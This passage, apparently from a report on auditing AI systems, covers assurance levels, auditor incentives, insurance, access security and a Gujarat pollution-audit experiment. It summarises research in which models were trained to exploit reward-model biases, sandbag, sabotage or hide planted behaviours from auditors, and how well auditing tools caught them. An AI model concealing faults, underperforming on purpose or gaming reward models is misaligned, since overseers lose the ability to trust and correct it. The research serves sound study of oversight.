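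On their four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, each step lets auditors rule out more:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; documents that don't match practice; any concealment |
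| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, decision records, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to look anywhere | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
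| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw |

At the first level, an auditor of the hospital assistant could report only that three weeks of testing had found no wrong doses. At the second, auditors would ask staff how they chose the test cases, and would have a good chance of noticing that children were missing from them. They would also check that they were examining the same model that the hospitals used. At the third, they could study the model's internals and training data, which could explain the fixed-dose habit. They could also watch for changes, such as somebody turning off the filter.

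Auditors would therefore begin to understand the organisation at the second level, but would not study the model's workings thoroughly until the third. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they guessed that the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. On that timetable, a vendor that wants its model explained before early 2027 will need its own staff or a narrower outside project.

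### When honesty pays

An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it or play it down. Reporting it may lose the client. Playing it down may ruin the auditor if the truth comes out. Let e be the chance that somebody exposes a lenient report and C the cost of exposure to the auditor. Let d be the chance that an honest report loses the client and V the value of the client's future business. On money alone, honesty pays when

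e × C > d × V

Suppose the auditor of the hospital assistant discovers the fixed-dose habit. Future contracts with the vendor are worth $2 million to the auditor, and an honest report has a 50% chance of ending them. A lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $10 million in lost clients and damages. The auditor therefore expects to lose $1 million by being honest but only $500,000 by being lenient, and so has a financial reason to be lenient. The table shows how this result changes under different arrangements. All the figures are invented.

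| Arrangement | Expected cost of leniency (e × C) | Expected cost of honesty (d × V) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | 50% × $2m = $1m | Leniency |
| A public body rechecks audits | 15% × $10m = $1.5m | 50% × $2m = $1m | Honesty |
| Somebody other than the vendor assigns the auditor | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | 10% × $2m = $0.2m | Honesty |
| Rechecks, but the client is three times as valuable | 15% × $10m = $1.5m | 50% × $6m = $3m | Leniency |
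| Rechecks, but the auditor has only $3m to lose | 15% × $3m = $0.45m | 50% × $2m = $1m | Leniency |

The fourth row raises a particular problem in frontier AI. Rules in other fields treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues accept the principle but point out that auditors of frontier companies may find it hard to stay under such a limit because there are so few of these companies.

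The chance of exposure also depends on how often the fault causes errors. A hospital group that sends 10,000 orders a week would see about ten errors a week from a fault that affects 1 order in 1,000, which would soon expose the auditor's leniency. A fault that affects 1 in a million would produce its first error after about two years on average, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. Auditors therefore have the least to fear from hiding rare faults, which are also the faults that testing is worst at finding.

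Auditors can be lazy as well as lenient. In the model in *Audit the Auditors* (2026), an auditor chooses how much effort to make, knowing that somebody may later verify the work. The best choice for the auditor is

effort = (chance that something is wrong) × (penalty) × (chance of verification) / (cost of effort)

Doubling the chance of verification doubles the auditor's effort, and so does doubling the penalty. When the people relying on the audit can commit in advance to a level of checking, a higher penalty also gives them reason to check more, because each check then produces more effort. The formula also implies that an auditor who expects to find nothing wrong will not look hard, so a vendor with a good reputation may get a careless audit.

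Neither formula includes professional pride, or the unconscious wish to please a client who has been friendly for months. Experiments are needed to show whether real auditors respond to such incentives, and researchers have tried several of these changes on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Letting insurers carry the risk

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that developers who choose their own examiners will end up with lenient ones. Weil, a law professor who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, compares them to the companies that shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The usual reply, that a government can license examiners and withdraw the licences of lenient ones, works only if the government has the technical expertise to recognise them. Private examiners were attractive because governments lacked that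 expertise.

Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would lose money on claims if it judged the risk too low, and lose customers if it judged the risk too high. In terms of the inequality, nobody has to expose a lenient assessment for the insurer to lose money, because it loses money whenever the harm occurs and the victims can claim. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. The insurer could employ its own specialists or hire an independent evaluator, who would answer to the insurer and its financial interest in an accurate assessment.

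Insurers have funded safety testing before. Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was a new cause of fires, and car insurers fund the institute that rates American cars for safety. Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories, apparently without compromising its work, but Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product such as a toaster are also the people it could hurt. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never bought it. The hospital assistant is an intermediate case, because a wrong dose harms the patient, but the hospital that bought the assistant may be held responsible.

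The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, disputes the lesson about credit ratings. It compared ratings paid for by issuers with ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments, and concluded that the issuer-paid ratings gave a stronger and less biased signal. Even among mortgage securities in the crisis, those with lower ratings defaulted more often. This is limited reassurance, because a rating agency can rank securities correctly and still rate them all too high. A hospital likewise needs to know whether the assistant is safe enough, as well as whether it is safer than a rival.

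The larger difficulty is that an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, an average cost to society of $100 million a year. An insurer with $10 billion of capital would lose an average of only $1 million a year, so its premium has to reflect only 1% of the harm. Weil concedes that premiums will not cover such extreme risks and would keep public oversight for them. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Developers could share the cost of very large disasters, as American nuclear operators do. Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, largely prevent catastrophes too. This is plausible for a stolen model but less obvious for a model that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity to do harm.

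Insurers may not want the job. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG and two other insurers have sought permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, and that a fourth considered the technology too much of a "black box". According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, one reason is that insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether the claimed controls exist. The market in insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such claims. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before any record of losses existed, and that they can charge more when a system is hard to evaluate.

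Even so, an insurer can charge more to cover an opaque system without understanding how it works. Insurance changes who hires the examiners and what they stand to lose, but someone must still examine the system. Insurers may also have an interest in the argument. The AI Underwriting Company, two of whose staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, helps fund Brundage's institute, AVERI, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

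A pooled fund would be simpler. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. This would lower d without requiring anyone to price a catastrophe, but the fund's managers would lose nothing if they chose badly. At their third level, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay, and they wanted progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026.

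### Whether enough people could do the work

The laboratories want to hire most of the people who could audit them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that, around the start of 2026, METR had 21 to 50 employees, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff. Many other experts own shares in frontier companies. Strict rules against hiring recent employees or shareholders as auditors would protect independence but might leave too few people to do the work.

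They compromise by setting stricter rules for the lead auditor than for the rest of the team. A lead auditor could not own a direct stake in the company, but someone who had recently left it could still do a narrow technical task if they disclosed any shares they held. They would also train academics and graduate students, and let accounting or security firms work alongside AI specialists. Schuett would similarly teach AI to internal auditors and auditing to AI governance experts.

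The shortage is less severe for some of the work. According to Gomez and colleagues, ordinary computer auditors already have most of the skills needed to check access controls, logs and incident plans, and governance audits depend mainly on interviews and documents. A vendor could find an auditor to check who can turn off the dose ceiling much more easily than one to work out how the model calculates a dose. If the law required audits, scarcity might make auditors slightly more independent, since a vendor could not easily replace one who criticized it.

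### Secrets and security

Giving outsiders deep access to a model creates new security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds. Somebody might steal the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it, or bypass its safeguards. An evaluator might leak information by accident, have a password stolen, or keep access after the work ends. The paper, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of frontier laboratories.

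Some of these things have happened. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In 2025 thieves stole access tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to take large amounts of data from the supplier's business customers. Most of the paper's examples did not involve safety evaluation, so they show that the risks are real but not how often auditors would cause them.

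Keeping auditors out would not remove the danger. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres, and OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied abilities from its models by sending them huge numbers of questions, which takes only black-box access. Hurel and colleagues conclude that companies should match their protections to each threat rather than restrict all access. They recommend giving each evaluator only the access the task needs, for a fixed time.

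Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that only some team members need to see the most sensitive material. Software can also let two organisations run a test together without either revealing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For the largest models, supervising auditors carefully is still the more practical way to protect secrets, but a company that supervises its auditors closely can learn what they are looking for.

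### False comfort

A favourable audit can make people less careful. The hospital might stop double-checking doses, or the vendor's board might stop asking questions. Schuett mentions a worry from research on external auditing that a company may gain more from being seen to undergo an audit than from what the auditors find. A company can also learn to satisfy the auditors' checklist without becoming safer.

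Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level, what the auditors left out and why, and the conditions under which the findings hold. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst. The findings would lapse when something important changed, so the hospital vendor would lose its clean report when the product manager turned off the dose ceiling. This would work only if somebody were monitoring the filter, which auditors at the first level do not do. A public body would inspect the auditors, as one in the United States has done for the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal.

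These measures help readers who study the report, but a hospital's purchasing department may notice only that the vendor has passed an audit. The risk of misunderstanding is greatest at the first level, which Brundage and colleagues admit would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Calling such an engagement an "assessment" would be an easy way to reduce that risk.

### Small vendors

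Even the cheapest engagement on Brundage and colleagues' scale would cost a vendor with $3 million in annual revenue at least a tenth of that revenue. They acknowledge that some start-ups might give up on a product for this reason. Weil, writing about frontier developers, argues that a company that cannot afford to insure what it does should slow down or do something else. That argument is stronger for a product that can kill people than for one that drafts emails.

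Small vendors have cheaper options. They could start with governance, where an experienced auditor can learn a lot from a few interviews, and hire an outside firm by the job. They could also split the cost of auditing the underlying model. If an audit of a frontier laboratory's model cost $1 million and 500 vendors built products on it, each vendor's share would be $2,000. Each would need to examine only what it had added, such as filters, data and training. In the hospital's case, though, the fixed-dose habit came from the vendor's last round of training. An audit of the laboratory's model would not reveal it, so the vendor would still have to find somebody able to examine its own version.

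## Experiments that vary what an auditor can see

Deep access is expensive for auditors and risky for vendors, so it matters how much more auditors find with it. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. As far as the public knew, companies had until then given outside auditors of the leading models little more than black-box access and summary documents. The paper's evidence was a survey of separate techniques. For example, researchers used gradients from open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then found that the attacks also worked on those closed models.

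They also argued that access to a model's activations can help an auditor assess its behavior on inputs nobody tries. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can talk to it as a conservative and as a liberal and look for pandering. An auditor who can also see the activations can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier does no better than chance, the chatbot probably has nothing to base pandering on, even in conversations the auditor never thought of.

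Casper and colleagues did not compare auditors who had different access to the same model. Researchers have since studied how access affects audits by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it.

### The auditing game of 2025

Anthropic ran the best-known of these tests, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Many chatbots learn from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers in place of a human judge. A reward model can have biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of helping the user. For the test, Anthropic trained a model to exploit such biases and hide that it was doing so.

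Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on an open model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited those biases, leaving out five. Finally, they trained it not to confess when another AI system interrogated it. The finished model exploited the five omitted biases too, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model. Concealment served the same aim, because one of the supposed biases was that reward models punish answers that admit to flaws in training.

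None of the four teams that investigated Anthropic's original model knew its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had only API access, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

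The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument but is weak evidence for it. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The successful teams also had two advantages, the weights and the training data, and the game could not show which mattered.

Later that year, Anthropic reran the game with AI agents in place of human teams so it could repeat the investigation many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, but running many at once and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both kinds of inside access helped, and the key tools were interpretability tools and a search engine that searched the training data by meaning. In one example, an agent examined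 the model's internals, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with it. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so these rates may be too high.

The hospital assistant is an example of how useful training data can be. Without looking at the model's activations, an engineer who suspected the fixed-dose habit could search the drafts that pharmacists had accepted, find that almost none were for children, and have a likely explanation within an hour.

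Auditors could also learn something about Anthropic's original model from its outputs alone. When researchers had it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% of the continuations revealed information about the biases. This method can't be used in an ordinary chat window, but it doesn't require access to the weights. In the replication, the method failed almost completely after the concealment training. What auditors can learn from black-box access therefore depends partly on how thoroughly someone has trained the model to hide its behavior.

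### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

A single test model is a poor basis for general conclusions. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviors, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of presenting fake solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behavior by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

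The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the test model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tools, more than 11,000 in all.

Three of the black-box tools let the agent change the form of the conversation by writing the first words of the model's answer, having the model write the user's next message, or giving the model plain text to continue. In some conditions a helper model wrote many varied prompts for these tools.

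| What the agent had besides chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from a standard automated audit | Black-box | 30.9% |
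| Activations adjusted to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper mattered far more than access to the model's internals. The average benefit of the five white-box tools the researchers tried depended on how the test models were trained. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the same concealment method. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

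Access to internals sometimes helped the agent find what it had missed through chat. One test model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into patterns a person can label. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs by giving the model text to continue, with the helper's prompts.

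Agents often had good evidence and failed to use it. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed patterns related to the format of competition problems, yet the agents asked general questions about coding and never tested for fake solutions. Adjusting activations for honesty hurt the audits because the model then reported faults it did not have, and the agents investigated those. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it.

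Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest that giving an auditor deeper access can make the audit worse if the auditor doesn't know how to use it. The results do not show that black-box access is enough. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. None of the 13 set-ups included a search of the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier game. Human experts might also make better use of a model's internals than Haiku 4.5 did. Anthropic warns that its own agents sometimes struggled where a person would not, such as in keeping track of a long investigation, which limits what we can learn about human auditors from such experiments.

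The scoring was also generous. An agent that made one correct guess and nine wrong ones received full marks, but a vendor given that report would have to investigate all ten.

### False alarms and natural faults

Every AuditBench model had something to find, so those experiments couldn't show how often auditors would accuse a sound model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included sound models in an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The other three were benign, but the team had given them odd habits to confuse the auditors.

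The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models, using conversations and classifiers trained on activations, and judged only one of the five correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they judged two correctly. Random guessing would average two and a half. Further training was still the most useful method, because a single correct example of a test question was enough to restore an underperforming model's full ability. But it sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better at removing the problem than at identifying which models had it.

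Anthropic had more success with saboteur models that had not been trained to conceal anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two benign ones.

Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Training a model on a narrow behavior changes a small part of its internals, and researchers can often read that change, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. The planted faults also came with documents or conversations that described or demonstrated them, and no such material exists for the fixed-dose habit. But the habit could be easier to find in one respect, because nobody trained the hospital assistant to deny it. Taylor and colleagues think that models trained directly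 to underperform may be harder to catch than models that come to do so by accident. The success rates from these games are therefore a poor guide to how often an auditor would find a real fault, and the comparisons between tools are more informative.

### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor who cannot see a model's internals might make up for it by sending more queries or analysing the answers more thoroughly. Goyal and colleagues measured how far this works. They varied three resources:

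- **Access.** The auditor sees only the model's output, then also the numerical scores behind it, then the activations of its hidden layers. (A network processes an input in a series of layers, and the hidden ones lie between input and output.) The researchers revealed these one at a time, starting nearest the output.
- **Data.** This is the number of queries the auditor can make, or the number of transcripts available.
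- **Compute.** The auditor in these experiments was a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. Its number of adjustable parameters stood for the computing power available.

For each combination of the three, the researchers trained a probe on examples with known answers and scored it on new ones, repeating this 64 times with different random choices. They then drew level curves, which connect combinations that gave equally good audits. If one curve passes through both "many queries, little access" and "few queries, much access", the auditor can trade queries for access. More access makes no difference where a curve runs parallel to the access axis.

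In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups. If a model approves 60% of loan applications from one group and 45% from the other, its fairness gap is

|0.60 − 0.45| = 0.15

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and let the probe make between 4 and 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is to be expected, because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who counts approvals among 50 applicants from each group has a standard error of up to 0.10, and the best way to reduce it is to ask about more applicants.

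The second task was to catch a vendor that cheats. For example, an auditor might send the hospital assistant an order for a 12 kg child, and the vendor might secretly return a plausible draft written for a different patient. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, pairing each query with a similar one that got the opposite answer. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

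When the probe saw only the outputs, its result was about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. Seeing the score behind the output added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. The probe therefore needed access to more than the outputs to do better, but even with every layer it averaged only about 0.69. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and keeps information that later layers lose. A vendor could also cheat by faking the activations, though it would have to fake many layers consistently.

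In the third task, the probe judged whether a language model was lying. The researchers used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They took transcripts in which a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. The scores were roughly as follows:

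| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, a probe given one hidden layer scored slightly higher than a probe given none but thirty times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For this task, a vendor could have given auditors nearly all the benefit by letting them see the activations of one layer. But the results varied by model. From the reply alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and for Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers.

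The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. In one kind, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For the changed answers, the score on two models was no better than chance, and revealing hidden layers made it slightly worse. More data also tended to lower the scores once the probes could see hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect signs of the instruction to lie, which was absent from some of the new cases.

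The level curves use the best of each set of 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test examples. An auditor in the field couldn't choose a probe this way, because nobody would know which replies were lies. But a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so their figures don't apply directly to language models. The access scale went only as far as activations and didn't include weights or training data.

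Even a very accurate probe does not give its user an understanding of the model. It turns activations into a number, much as a test turns outputs into a score, and a person can use it without knowing what it detects. Someone who knew what it detects could have predicted which new lies it would miss. Similarly, a probe for wrong doses might stop working well once the children's ward opened.

### Three levels of access

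These experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Proposals for standard levels start from the model instead. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
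| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A much larger jump, or a release decision that depends on the results |

These levels, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, describe only what an evaluator receives. Charnock and colleagues wrote them to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. They based the levels on the code's wording, earlier research and discussions with experts.

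The scale has two weaknesses. It raises access to the model and information about it together, although for some faults searching the training data may be more useful than examining activations, and may carry different security risks. It also matches access to the size of the jump in capability, which is partly what the evaluation is supposed to measure, so a company that underestimates its new model would offer evaluators AL1 when they needed AL3.

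Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a separate part of access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time lets evaluators design tests for each model, correct mistakes and repeat surprising results, but it also takes up the company's staff time and may delay the release.

### How far anyone can explain a network

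White-box access is more valuable if people can interpret what they see. Researchers long believed they could learn little from individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, because one neuron often responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

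Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that this pessimism was mistaken. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Responses that look like a random mixture often developed in steps. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

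Research at Anthropic suggests the same. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron respond and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and one about the fourth Gospel. The pairing seems arbitrary without seeing what the neuron adds. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

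Explaining one answer is still much harder than labelling one neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as "sparse", meaning that only a small share matter at any moment. But inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need more neurons, even though these are a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many neurons for each token (a word or part of a word) as the smallest.

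Even a small share of unexplained neurons could be a problem at that scale. Suppose that 3% of the hospital assistant's neurons are unexplained, and that a dose depends on 50 neurons that are effectively a random sample. The chance that an engineer can explain all 50 is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 200 neurons, it is about 0.2%. But the engineer may not need to explain every neuron. To tell whether the assistant multiplies by body weight or gives a fixed dose, it might be enough to find the neurons that represent body weight, switch them off and see whether the dose changes.

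Neurons have already proved useful for finding faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text, though usually less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that most of the methods they studied that are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. A test of what the model knows could give the same low score whether the knowledge was hidden or removed.

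The technique most relevant to the hospital assistant compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. It helped an auditor discover behaviors that, like the fixed-dose habit, came from fine-tuning. But it requires the weights of both models, which a small vendor working through an API may not have.

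## Experiments on auditors' pay, separate teams and diversity

Commercial auditors might lose a client by finding a fault, a risk nobody faced in the auditing games. Good tools are little use to an auditor who would rather not report what they reveal. One large field experiment, among factories in western India, tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

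Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to include people with relevant degrees, barred audit firms from staying with a plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

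Plants bought favourable reports anyway. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, although doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different system on the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and made four changes there for two years:

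- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges took 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

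The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers made surprise visits to a sample of those plants too. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported almost 85%. Under the new system, this gap was about 80% smaller.

Readings of dust from boiler chimneys show what many auditors had been doing. The table gives the share that fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

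| Plants | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hired their own auditors | 73% | 19% |
| In the new system | 39% | 14% |

If plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the re-check readings would have clustered there too. The auditors had apparently invented figures that looked legal but not suspiciously good. The new system reduced this practice but did not end it.

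In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations when the plant was not paying them. The difference between the systems therefore did not arise simply because more honest firms had volunteered for the new one.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be a fall of roughly 43 mg per litre from an average of 191, where the limit is 30. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

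Accurate audits reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them, especially against the dirtiest plants. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers without random assignment.

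### What carries over to AI audits

A vendor that picks and pays its own auditor is using Gujarat's old system. The experiment is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt an audit despite professional rules. It is also good evidence that auditors report more honestly when honesty costs them less and false reports are more likely to be exposed, as the incentive model predicts. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

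But the Gujarat auditors already knew how to measure pollution. An AI auditor can be honest and still fail, as the UK AI Security Institute's team did when it first judged five models and got four wrong. Paying that team from a common fund would not have improved its judgment.

Explanations are also harder to re-check than test results. Someone could re-run the hospital assistant's 10,000 test orders overnight and compare the results, but to check an explanation they have to turn it into a prediction. If an auditor reports that the assistant multiplies the dose by body weight, for example, a checker might predict 180 mg for a 12 kg child and test whether that is right. Accuracy bonuses could then go to auditors whose explanations predict new cases well.

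An auditor who reports less often is also less likely to be re-checked. If engineers re-check a random 20% of visits, an auditor who invents the figures on ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI auditor who writes one misleading report a year has only a 20% chance of having it re-checked. Re-checks in frontier AI would have to cover a much larger share of reports to have the same effect.

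Random assignment also works better with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while frontier AI has a handful of evaluators who will keep evaluating the same few companies. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a small market may guard their reputations more carefully, but they cite recent American history as evidence that concern for reputation isn't enough without oversight.

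They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Longer assignments would suit anyone trying to understand an AI system, but they also give the auditor more time to become friendly with the vendor. Some psychologists believe auditors cannot remain impartial once they are closely involved in a client's affairs. The Gujarat results show that better incentives can counteract much of the bias, at least over two years.

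### Twenty-seven programs for one task

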